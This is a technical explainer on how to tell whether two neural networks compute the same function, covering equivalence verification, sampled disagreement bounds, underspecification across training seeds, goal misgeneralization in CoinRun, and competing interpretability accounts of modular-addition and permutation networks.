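Equality is easy to check for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Each unit folds the output along a single straight boundary, so one can take the difference of the two networks, group the units that share a boundary, and check that their folds cancel and no linear part remains. Equality is also easy to check for tanh networks with one hidden layer. Farrugia-Roberts gives an algorithm that removes redundant units, makes the remaining incoming weights positive and sorts the units. Two networks compute the same function exactly when this algorithm turns them into the same network.

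Checking whether an output stays below a given limit is harder than checking exact equality. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that checking such a limit is coNP-hard even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one output. The result holds for every input domain that contains an open region, however small.

### How an equivalence verifier works

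Engineers seldom need exact equality. They may want to replace a network with a smaller or rounded version and prove that the outputs never differ by more than some tolerance on a bounded box of inputs, such as all inputs between 0 and 1. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) calls this epsilon-equivalence and proves that checking it for ReLU networks is coNP-complete. Programs called equivalence verifiers still attempt these proofs, because the worst case does not always arise.

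A basic verifier calculates limits on each unit's value across the whole box, then combines them into limits on the difference between the outputs. If these are within the tolerance, it has a proof. Otherwise it looks for an input that breaks the tolerance, and if it finds none, it splits the box into smaller pieces and tries again. The two XOR networks show why splitting helps:

| Inputs a and b | Limits on the textbook network | Limits on the absolute-difference network | Limits on the difference | Actual difference |
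|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from 0 to 1 | −2 to 2 | 0 to 2 | −4 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| Both from 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |

If the tolerance is 0.25, the limits for the large box are too loose to prove anything, but those for the small box prove that the networks are equivalent there. The verifier could then try the point (0.5, 0.5), where the outputs are 1 and 0, and report that the networks aren't equivalent on the full square. If the tolerance were 1.1, the outputs wouldn't differ by more than that at any point, so the verifier would have to keep splitting until every piece passed.

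Splitting each input's range into ten gives 100 pieces with two inputs and ten billion with ten. Many verifiers therefore split on whether a unit is on or off instead, and use the limits to rule out most combinations early. A common test case is ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each has five inputs and 300 ReLU units. Two of them together have about 10^180 on/off patterns, so a verifier can succeed only by ruling out nearly all of them in large groups. Exact methods of this kind are far from feasible for large language models, which have millions of units.

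Differential verification makes it easier to bound the difference between two networks' outputs when the networks are nearly the same. Suppose one network computes ReLU(x) and a rounded copy computes ReLU(1.01x), with x between 0 and 1. Bounding each output separately gives ranges of 0 to 1 and 0 to 1.01, which allow a difference as large as 1.01. Differential verification tracks the difference directly. The inputs to the two ReLUs differ by at most 0.01, and a ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, so the outputs also differ by at most 0.01.

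When only the chosen label matters, an engineer can ask for top-1 equivalence, meaning that both networks always give the same answer the highest score. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) proves that finding a violation of top-1 equivalence is NP-complete, as it is for epsilon-equivalence. Top-1 equivalence tends to fail over large input boxes because a tiny change in the scores can switch the label wherever a network's top two scores are nearly equal. Even an excellent copy is therefore likely to disagree with the original somewhere near a boundary between labels.

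*Revisiting Differential Verification* therefore also considers a weaker claim that applies only where the reference network is confident. For example, one might require the two networks to give the same label wherever the reference network gives its top answer a probability of at least 90%. Every other answer then has a probability of at most 10%, so the top logit exceeds each of the others by at least the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. If no logit differs by more than 1 between the two networks, that lead can shrink by at most 2, so the label stays the same.

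Requiring agreement only on the part of the box where the reference network is at least 90% confident makes the proof easier by narrowing the input domain. The two networks may then disagree in any way elsewhere, including on ordinary but ambiguous inputs. The narrower domain may also include meaningless inputs, since a network can be confident about random noise. Swapping the roles of the two networks can give a different domain, because the copy may be confident in different places. One network can therefore be a safe replacement for another in this sense without the reverse being true.

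Researchers can measure how much of the deployment distribution falls inside the confident region only by running the reference network on realistic inputs. For networks too large to verify, they can test random inputs and statistically bound how often the two networks disagree. For a few small networks, they have instead built proofs from an explanation of how the network works.

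## Sampled comparisons of networks trained on the same data

Equivalence verifiers are far too slow for language models, so researchers usually estimate the disagreement rate from a sample of inputs. The estimate is good evidence about the distribution the sample came from. It may also be evidence about the inputs a network receives in use, depending on how the two distributions are related.

### What a sample can establish

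Suppose two networks give the same output on 10,000 inputs drawn independently from a distribution P. If they disagreed on an input from P with probability p, the chance of no disagreement in the sample would be (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. That value is the 95% upper bound on their disagreement rate, and it allows about 300,000 disagreements in a billion inputs from P. For n inputs without a disagreement, the bound is about 3/n, so a bound of one in a billion would take about three billion such inputs.

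The size of the networks and the number of possible inputs play no part in this calculation, which is why sampling stays practical when verification doesn't. But the inputs have to come from P. Suppose the networks will instead meet inputs from a deployment distribution Q, and no input is more than k times as likely under Q as under P. The disagreement rate under Q is the sum of the probabilities Q(x) over all inputs x on which the networks differ. Each of these is at most k × P(x), so

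disagreement rate in deployment ≤ k × disagreement rate on P.

With k = 10, the bound of 3 in 10,000 becomes 3 in 1,000, or three million disagreements in a billion uses.

If some deployment inputs never occur under P, no finite k covers them, and the networks could disagree on every one without the sample showing it. If these make up 2% of deployment inputs, we can conclude only that the deployment disagreement rate is at most 2% plus k times the sampled rate, where k now covers just the other inputs.

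For text, k can be enormous even when two distributions look similar. If each of the 1,000 tokens in a prompt is 1% more likely in deployment, given the tokens before it, the whole prompt is about 21,000 times as likely. Multiplying 3 in 10,000 by 21,000 gives more than 1, so the bound doesn't rule out any rate of disagreement. The networks may still agree almost everywhere in deployment, but the sample alone can't show that they do.

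### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) compared 100 networks, each made by fine-tuning (further training) the same copy of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They fine-tuned on a dataset called MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The 100 runs differed only in the starting weights of a small output layer and the order of the training examples, both of which are usually set by a random seed.

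Every network scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on 9,815 new examples from the same source as the training data. On average, two networks gave the same label on 93.1% of the examples. If each had been right 84% of the time and their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on about 72%. All 100 networks were right on 6,526 examples, and all were wrong on 526.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the networks on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that detects reliance on shortcuts, such as answering "implies" whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. On the pairs where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. Guessing would score 50%, because HANS counts only two answers, "implies" and "does not imply".

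| First sentence | Second sentence (not implied) | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer | The lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists | The artists saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge | The athlete saw the judge | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| The student was stopped by the doctor | The student stopped the doctor | 0% | 4% | 1% |

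The networks performed similarly on some kinds of pair. Nearly all failed on passive sentences (the last row), and nearly all succeeded on pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer.

The results are consistent with the density-ratio bound. The disagreement rate on ordinary MNLI examples was 6.9%, so if some kind of sentence pair is at least about 15 times as common in deployment as in MNLI, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits the disagreement rate.

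The networks that did well on HANS also seem to differ internally from those that did badly. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up study by Juneja and colleagues, who grouped the 100 networks by their weights. Two networks belong to the same group, or "basin", if a path between their weights exists along which the training error doesn't rise much. These groups almost matched the division by success on the shortcut pairs. The failing group treated a sentence much like an unordered bag of words, while the other group used its syntax.

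### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found similar variation in image, medical and language networks. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. They looked for training runs that fail differently in deployment, because these indicate that the data do not determine which rule a network learns. If the failures had the more familiar explanation of misleading training data, such as images in which doctors have drawn ink marks around the skin lesions they suspect, repeated runs of the same procedure should all fail in the same way.

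For images, they trained 50 copies of a standard classifier, ResNet-50, with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much bigger image collection. They measured how often two copies gave different labels on ImageNet, the usual test, and on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings and positions.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet disagreement | ObjectNet accuracy | ObjectNet disagreement |
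|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 16.0% | 25.9% | 50.9% |
| BiT | 86.2% | 6.4% | 52.0% | 25.3% |

Some of the extra disagreement on ObjectNet arises because networks that make more errors have more opportunities to differ. D'Amour and colleagues therefore checked whether some copies were consistently better than others, by comparing the spread of their scores with the spread expected if errors fell on the copies at random. The scores varied significantly more than that on ObjectNet (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50) but not on ImageNet (p = 0.203). The effect was larger on pixelated images, where the standard deviation of accuracy between ResNet-50 copies was 2.4 percentage points, about twenty times that on ordinary images.

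The medical evidence is weaker. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease performed similarly on photographs from camera types used in training and varied more on a camera type absent from training, but the test on the new camera type had only 287 images. Ten skin-condition networks varied more than expected by chance on one of four skin types (p = 0.03), which is weak evidence because four skin types were tested.

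For language, D'Amour and colleagues trained five BERT models from scratch and fine-tuned each one 20 times on MNLI. All 100 networks scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the ordinary test. The rank correlation between this score and the HANS score was 0.07, so choosing the best network on the ordinary test would hardly have helped on HANS. The pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed both mattered. McCoy and colleagues had guessed that the pretraining seed would matter but hadn't tested it, since all their networks started from the same pretrained BERT.

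Part of any spread in test error comes from the test set, because a finite test set suits some networks better than others by chance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this noise from real differences, using 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of a smaller and a larger BERT on recognising paraphrases. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. The estimated standard deviation of the error over the whole data distribution was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. Most of the smaller model's spread was noise from the test set, while nearly all of the larger model's reflected real differences between runs.

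### Game agents and the moved coin

Networks from different training runs can also agree with one another and still have learned a different rule from the one their designers wanted. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and receiving a reward only for reaching the coin. They trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels. The coin was at the right-hand end of every level, so "reach the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" required the same behaviour.

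When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. To test whether the agents were heading for the end wall, the researchers made it passable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, the agent kept going right. In a *CoinRun* replication (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent, which gives a sense of how much of its success was accidental.

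The same thing happened with every seed that Langosco and colleagues tried, so comparing two of these agents would not have exposed the problem, even on levels with a moved coin. It is more useful to compare them with agents trained slightly differently. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents went for the moved coin far more often. On levels with the coin at the right, both kinds of agent end up in the same place. Final position is a sensible output to compare here because their exact moves may differ.

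The 2% also affects what can be concluded from sampled training levels. If every training level has its coin at the right, the sample never includes levels with the coin elsewhere, so it gives no bound on disagreement there. If 2% of training levels place the coin at random, any level is at most 50 times as likely in the random version of the game as in training. Finding no disagreement on 10,000 sampled training levels would then bound the disagreement rate at 0.0003 in training, and so at 50 × 0.0003, or 1.5%, in the random version.

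Behaviour can still be good without a bound. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports another replication in which the training levels had coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level. The agent then coped with coins placed anywhere, although no sample from those training levels could have guaranteed this.

Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. This choice is harder to call a mistake, because "go to the line" and "go to the yellow thing" led to the same object, and so the same reward, in every training maze.

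### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Repeated runs of newer language models usually still get similar scores on ordinary tests. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) reports a method for improving a model by training it on its own answers. With three seeds on Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, the standard deviation was at most 1.2 points on each of four standard benchmarks. *PolyPythias* (2025) retrained a family of open language models so that each of five sizes had ten seeds, and concludes that training is largely stable, with some exceptions.

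*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports larger gaps between three versions of a 35-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned with different seeds to reason in Greek. Accuracy differed by 7.7 points between seeds, and the proportion of replies without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. But all three versions reasoned in Greek every time and at similar length, so whether they look like the same model depends on which aspect of the output one compares.

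Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, provide the nearest recent counterpart to the BERT experiment. They fine-tuned language models with up to 32 billion parameters on 128 examples, with three runs each. For the largest model, OLMo2 32B, the results depended on the training set:

- After training on SNLI, an older dataset for the same task as MNLI, it scored 98.0% ± 0.1 on the matching test and 66.7% ± 2.7 on HANS.
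- After training on MNLI, it scored 87.4% ± 12.0 on the matching test and 61.5% ± 7.4 on HANS.

Three runs can't show the extremes that a hundred can, and 128 examples are very few, so we can't tell from these figures whether the spread on HANS has narrowed since 2019.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the full next-token probability distributions of models trained from five seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Early in training, all the models mostly predicted common words whatever the context, so their outputs became more alike. When the models started to use context, their outputs diverged, and those of the larger models then slowly converged again. The smallest models' outputs ended about as far apart as they had begun. On rare tokens, the models' outputs ended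 further apart than before training, even though each model's predictions had kept improving.

The largest spread appears in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026). Yang and Park trained 278 small transformers, identical except for their seed, on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code, so a network had to infer the map from the statements. The final training losses were all within a 5% band.

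Yang and Park then fine-tuned each network to calculate the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. In training, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. On new questions of this kind, the median network scored 89%. On questions that mixed the two regions, scores ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 networks reached 30%. For most networks, changing the fine-tuning seed affected the results much less than changing the original training seed.

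Separately built models, which usually have different training data, also differ widely in their answers. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Models with accuracy above 60% disagreed on 16% to 38% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 17% to 32% of the GPQA questions. Two models that each answer 70% of questions correctly can disagree on anywhere from none to 60% of them. At 90% accuracy the maximum is 20%, and it falls to zero as accuracy approaches 100%.

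These disagreements can matter in practice. Yang and Wang had eight models grade pupils' essays from a trial of a reading programme. The estimated benefit ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 depending on the model, compared with 0.44 from human graders.

Larger models seem to disagree less, but these studies don't show that the differences on unfamiliar inputs have disappeared. Copies of BiT disagreed with each other less than copies of ResNet-50 did, and the larger language models in the study by Fehlauer and colleagues came closer together. But none of these studies involved training a current frontier model from scratch many times, which would be extremely expensive.

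Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that studying a behaviour across seeds already involves a choice about what to explain. Researchers who average over the runs treat the differences between runs as noise, but anyone asking whether two networks learned the same rule needs to explain those differences.

### Equal performance and equal mechanism

In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) examine the inference from similar outputs to similar inner workings. Their examples come from brain research, where people often argue that a network works as the brain does because the two match on some task or measurement. They reconstruct this reasoning as the rule that if a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, then it does what humans do.

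Anyone who accepts this rule must also accept that a model will not correlate with the human data if it does not do what humans do. Guest and Martin observe that researchers don't reason this way. A tiny change to the pixels, invisible to people, can make a network label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. Researchers then propose adjusting the network or its training, but keep the earlier correlation as evidence.

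The converse rule, that a model using the same mechanism as humans will produce matching outputs, is more defensible. Under that rule, inferring the same mechanism from matching outputs is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Very different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, as the two logical formulas for XOR do.

The conclusion therefore doesn't follow with certainty, but matching outputs could still be strong evidence, because a coincidence is very unlikely on a rich enough test set. If a rival procedure gives a different output on a share d of the inputs from which the test is drawn, it will match on all n test inputs with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. For d = 1% and n = 1,000, that is about 1 in 23,000. But if d is 0, the rival passes however long the test is. For example, a network that has memorised its training examples in modular addition matches one with a general method on all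 of those examples.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, every string either was properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same type.

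Li and colleagues then tested strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of each bracket but aren't nested. Some networks followed the nesting rule and others the counting rule. A third group judged these strings by their first symbol. These networks can't have used that rule on the ordinary test, because it misclassifies half of the negative examples there. A network may therefore follow one rule on familiar inputs and another on unfamiliar ones, and testing only familiar inputs wouldn't reveal the difference.

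A different test would have easily separated nesting from counting. Of the 1,048,576 bracket strings of length 20, 184,756 have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and only 16,796 of these are properly nested, so the two rules disagree on about 16% of all strings. The chance that a hundred strings chosen uniformly at random would include no disagreement is about 3 in 100 million. The reply to Guest and Martin works well here because we know both rules and can choose a distribution on which they differ.

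For natural language, nobody has a complete list of rival rules, and a single difficult test is a poor substitute for one. D'Amour and colleagues found that a BERT network's score on one stress test was usually a weak predictor of its score on another. Boglioni and colleagues likewise found no consistent relationship between performance on different shifted test sets after controlling for performance on the ordinary test set. A test set that is rich in the required sense therefore has to vary in many ways at once.

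Even a test that establishes which function a network computes may not show how the network computes it. Li and colleagues found attention heads whose activity tracked whether brackets were nested. Networks with such heads usually followed the nesting rule, but disabling the heads showed that some had been making the network less likely to follow it. The heads therefore predicted the network's behaviour well but did not produce it.

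Output tests can also miss differences in what networks learn from further training, as Yang and Park's experiment shows. They trained two badly generalising networks to copy the next-token probabilities of a network that generalised well. Agreement on the most likely token rose from 81% to between 83% and 84%, but after fine-tuning the two still scored about 7% on the mixed-region questions. When they were instead trained to copy the better network's internal states, they scored 28% and 27%. The outputs matched only partly, so this isn't a case of equal functions with different mechanisms. It is closer to Evans's example of two speakers who understand the same sentences but differ in what they can learn next.

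## Small networks tested on every input: modular addition

Some tasks have so few inputs that researchers can test a network on every one. The most studied example is modular addition, as on a clock face, where the modulus is 12 and 10 + 3 = 1. With modulus 59, the inputs are the 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 58, and a computer can run a small network on all of them in moments.

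Two networks that add correctly on all 3,481 pairs are extensionally equivalent on that domain if we compare only their labels. Their logits may still differ, and so may the steps they use to reach the answers. Since 2023, researchers have argued about whether such networks run one algorithm or several.

### Right on the training pairs and wrong elsewhere

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. They trained it on a random 30% of the 12,769 input pairs (about 3,830) and tested it on all the others.

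The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) before rising to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". Before the jump, the network matched a correct adder on 30% of the domain and was mostly wrong on the rest.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the final network's method and used it to re-examine earlier stages of training. The method relies on a few wave frequencies, so they deleted those frequencies from the logits, or deleted everything else, and measured how the error changed. They found three phases:

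- Up to epoch 1,400, the network did not use these frequencies. It had memorised the training pairs.
- From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, deleting the frequencies did more and more damage on the training pairs, although the ordinary error stayed flat on both training and test pairs. The general method was gradually replacing the memorised answers.
- From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the memorised part disappeared and accuracy on the test pairs jumped.

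For about 8,000 epochs, then, the way the network computed its answers to the training pairs changed, but the answers did not. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, which pulls weights towards 0 throughout training and so favours the general method because it needs smaller weights. Without weight decay or something similar, their networks never switched to the general method. With enough training pairs, the errors on training and test pairs fell together.

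### Adding angles and adding points

The general method starts by placing the numbers on a circle. For modulus n and a whole number k, called the frequency, the number a goes to the point

E_a = (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/n.

With k = 1 the numbers go round in order, like the hours on a clock. Other frequencies put them in a different order.

The network then adds the two angles, which it can do by multiplying coordinates:

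- cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
- sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally it gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c)).

When n is prime, this score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other.

A single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. With modulus 113 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbour scores 0.998. Networks therefore add up the scores from several frequencies. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbour about −2. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores almost 1 at frequency 14, because 8 × 14 = 112 steps are almost a full turn, but it scores −0.99 at frequency 35.

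A weighted sum of these five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with this sum, the network's error fell, so the remaining 5% is probably noise and not a second method.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the Clock algorithm and described another, the Pizza algorithm. The Pizza algorithm places the numbers on the same circle but adds the two points as vectors:

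E_a + E_b = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The direction of this vector depends on a + b, and its length depends on a − b. The vectors for all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre of the circle, and the lines for different answers divide the disc like slices of a pizza.

Some pairs lie on the opposite side of the centre from others with the same answer, so the network must double the angle to bring them together. Absolute values are enough for this, because

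|cos t| − |sin t| = cos(2t) / (|cos t| + |sin t|),

and the divisor is always between 1 and 1.42. The left-hand side is therefore a rough version of cos(2t), and networks improve on it by combining more units. ReLU units can compute absolute values, as those in the |a − b| network for XOR do. The final score for c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The table follows three pairs whose sum is 21 modulo 59 through both algorithms, with k = 1.

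| Pair | Clock's internal point | Pizza's vector | Clock's score for 21 | Pizza's score for 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 11) | angle 128°, length 1 | angle 64°, length 2.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| (0, 21) | angle 128°, length 1 | angle 64°, length 0.87 | 1 | 0.44 |
| (30, 50) | angle 128°, length 1 | angle 244°, length 0.97 | 1 | 0.48 |

Both algorithms give 21 its highest score for all three pairs, so their labels agree, but their logits differ. A Pizza network with only this circle would answer 21 to both 10 + 11 and 0 + 21, but by a smaller margin for 0 + 21.

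The algorithms also differ in which inputs they distinguish. The Clock's internal point depends only on the answer, so the 3,481 pairs share 59 points. The Pizza's vector is the same for a pair and its reverse, such as (0, 21) and (21, 0), but otherwise differs between pairs, which gives 1,770 points. Similarly, the hidden layers of the two XOR networks merged different pairs of inputs.

The Pizza algorithm works badly when two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their vectors almost cancel. At k = 1, the pair (0, 29) gives a vector of length 0.05. Other frequencies put the same numbers at different positions. One Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues studied used frequencies 17, 3 and 44, which multiply the scores for this pair by 0.44, 0.08 and 0.39, so two of the three circles still give a clear answer. When they kept only one circle, the network's accuracy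 fell to 32.8%.

### One algorithm or several

Zhong and colleagues used modulus 59, trained each network on 80% of the pairs, and kept only networks that got all the remaining pairs right. They compared transformers with ordinary attention to transformers whose attention weights were constant. Ordinary attention multiplies quantities computed from the input, as the Clock algorithm requires. With constant attention, the network works mainly with the sum of the two points, which suits the Pizza algorithm.

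They proposed two measures for distinguishing the algorithms:

- Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to a tiny change in E_a and to the same change in E_b. It is 1 if the responses always match, as they must if the network uses only the sum of the two points. One constant-attention network scored 0.99 and one ordinary network scored 0.33.
- Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. It is close to 0 for a Pizza network, whose correct logit depends on the difference. The same two networks scored 0.17 and 0.85.

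Gradient symmetricity goes slightly beyond the 3,481 inputs, because it describes how the outputs would change if a number's point moved off its place on the circle. Distance irrelevance uses only the outputs, and Zhong and colleagues treat it as the deciding test for the Pizza. They had proved that any linear combination of the sines and cosines of a and b that treats a and b alike contains the factor cos(w(a − b)/2). Many arrangements of units can therefore produce the Pizza's pattern of logits, and Zhong and colleagues define the algorithm by that pattern.

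By this definition, Clock and Pizza networks compute the same function if we compare their labels, but not if we compare their logits. Equal logits would be too strict a test of whether two networks use the same algorithm, though, since two Clock networks with different frequencies also have different logits.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the attention continuously from constant to ordinary. The networks changed from Pizza to Clock at a fairly sharp point, which was closer to ordinary attention in wider networks. Some networks near that point seemed to mix the two algorithms, and one very wide network with ordinary attention met the criteria for a Pizza. Many other networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached full accuracy passed a strict test for circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of the deeper ones did.

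McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza networks run the same algorithm at a more abstract level. Their account builds on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. This works because 91 = 7 × 13. The number 59 is prime, so it has no such factors.

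McCracken and colleagues propose that networks do something similar with sets of numbers that are merely close together on a circle, which they call approximate cosets. At frequency 17, numbers that differ by 7 are neighbours, because 7 × 17 = 119 is one more than two full turns of 59. The five numbers closest to 21 on each circle of the Pizza network described above are:

| Frequency | Five numbers closest to 21 on the circle |
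|---|---|
| 17 | 7, 14, 21, 28, 35 |
| 3 | 40, 1, 21, 41, 2 |
| 44 | 13, 17, 21, 25, 29 |

Only 21 is in all three sets. A real unit is active on a wider set and most active in the middle of it, so the network adds up graded scores and picks the answer with the highest total.

The number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues prove a formula for how many random frequencies are enough, with 95% probability, to keep every wrong answer's score at least a tenth below the right one's. It gives six for modulus 59 and nine for a modulus a hundred times larger. They also found logarithmic growth in trained networks of several kinds. When the modulus was 66, the networks favoured frequencies that divide 66, for which the sets are exact. But networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learned every available frequency, and McCracken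 and colleagues don't know why.

They call their account a template that allows different low-level implementations, and compare it to a standard graph-search method that programmers can write with different data structures. On this account, a Clock and a Pizza are two implementations of the same template. A network that has memorised all 3,481 answers gives the same labels but does not fit the template.

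Several of the same researchers later compared the networks at a lower level. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, started from the finding that a typical unit in the first hidden layer receives

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′),

where φ and φ′ are fixed shifts. If the two shifts are equal, this input is

cos φ × (cos(wa) + cos(wb)) − sin φ × (sin(wa) + sin(wb)),

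which depends only on the vector E_a + E_b. All the units with that frequency together then represent a point in the Pizza's disc. If the shifts are unrelated, the units represent E_a and E_b separately. The possible pairs of points on two circles form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, and none of the 3,481 input pairs merge.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four kinds. Networks with constant attention, networks with ordinary attention and networks that simply add the two embeddings all had the disc. Networks that concatenate the embeddings (place them side by side) had the torus. They also found the disc in a network that Zhong and colleagues published as an example of a Clock. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training.

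There is strong evidence that the two kinds of transformer share a disc in the first layer, but they differ in some respects. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared them using a statistical distance that is 0 for identical distributions. For the inputs that activate units most, the distance was 0.03, compared with 0.17 or more between either kind and the concatenating networks. For gradient symmetricity, it was 0.78, more than half the largest distance between any two of the four kinds of network (1.35). Some units in the networks with ordinary attention also carried the Clock's term in a + b, so attention seems to do a little of the multiplication.

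| Comparison | What has to match | Constant and ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Complete test of labels | The answer to every pair | Same |
| Zhong and colleagues | How the correct logit and the gradients depend on a and b | Usually two algorithms |
| McCracken and colleagues | A template of a few frequencies and approximate cosets | One algorithm |
| Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues | The shape formed by the first layer's unit inputs | Same disc |

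Most of these conclusions are compatible, because "the same algorithm" has no single agreed meaning. But Zhong and colleagues thought that networks with ordinary attention compute the angle of a + b before the hidden layer, and the later measurements are evidence against this for most units.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard the torus and the disc as members of one family, because adding the two points turns the torus into the disc. By this standard, the concatenating networks are also similar to the others. The standard is looser than requiring the same disc, since (0, 21) and (21, 0) are different points on the torus but the same point on the disc.

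All these accounts start from the circle, and researchers are still working out why it appears. One theory of classifiers predicts that a network will spread its classes as far apart as possible, which for modulus 97 would take 96 dimensions. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, argue that spreading out improves the fit only slightly, while a circle needs only two dimensions and so reduces the weight-decay penalty by much more. On their account, the output weights settle into a plane first and the embeddings then follow. This explains the circular networks better than the many that failed Zhong and colleagues' test.

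### Networks that combine permutations

Numbers under modular addition form a group, which is a set with a reversible way of combining any two members into another member. Researchers have also trained networks on groups of permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. Five items have 120 permutations, and applying two in a row gives another permutation. The domain has 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs, so testing every input is again easy.

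In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed a generalisation of the Clock that also covers combining permutations. A matrix can represent each permutation, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their permutations. In their proposal, the network multiplies the matrices for a and b by the inverse of the matrix for a candidate answer c, then adds up the diagonal entries of the result, a sum called the trace. The trace is largest when c is the right answer. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the Clock's score.

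Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same task with the same kind of network and came to a different conclusion. They found that nearly every unit's input takes only a few values, and that the value depends on one fact about each permutation. For example, a unit may help determine whether the combined permutation moves item 5 to place 1. That happens exactly when the first permutation puts item 5 in the place whose item the second moves to place 1. Suppose the five places have the codes 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The unit takes the code of the place whose item the second permutation moves to place 1, and subtracts the code of the place where the first puts item 5. The result is 0 if the two places match and nonzero otherwise.

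There are 25 such questions, one for each combination of item and place, and together their answers identify the permutation. A set of permutations that share such a feature is a coset. Stander and colleagues found several types of coset in the networks but no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a simple case involving single numbers. Most of the patterns that Chughtai and colleagues had reported would also appear in a network that uses cosets.

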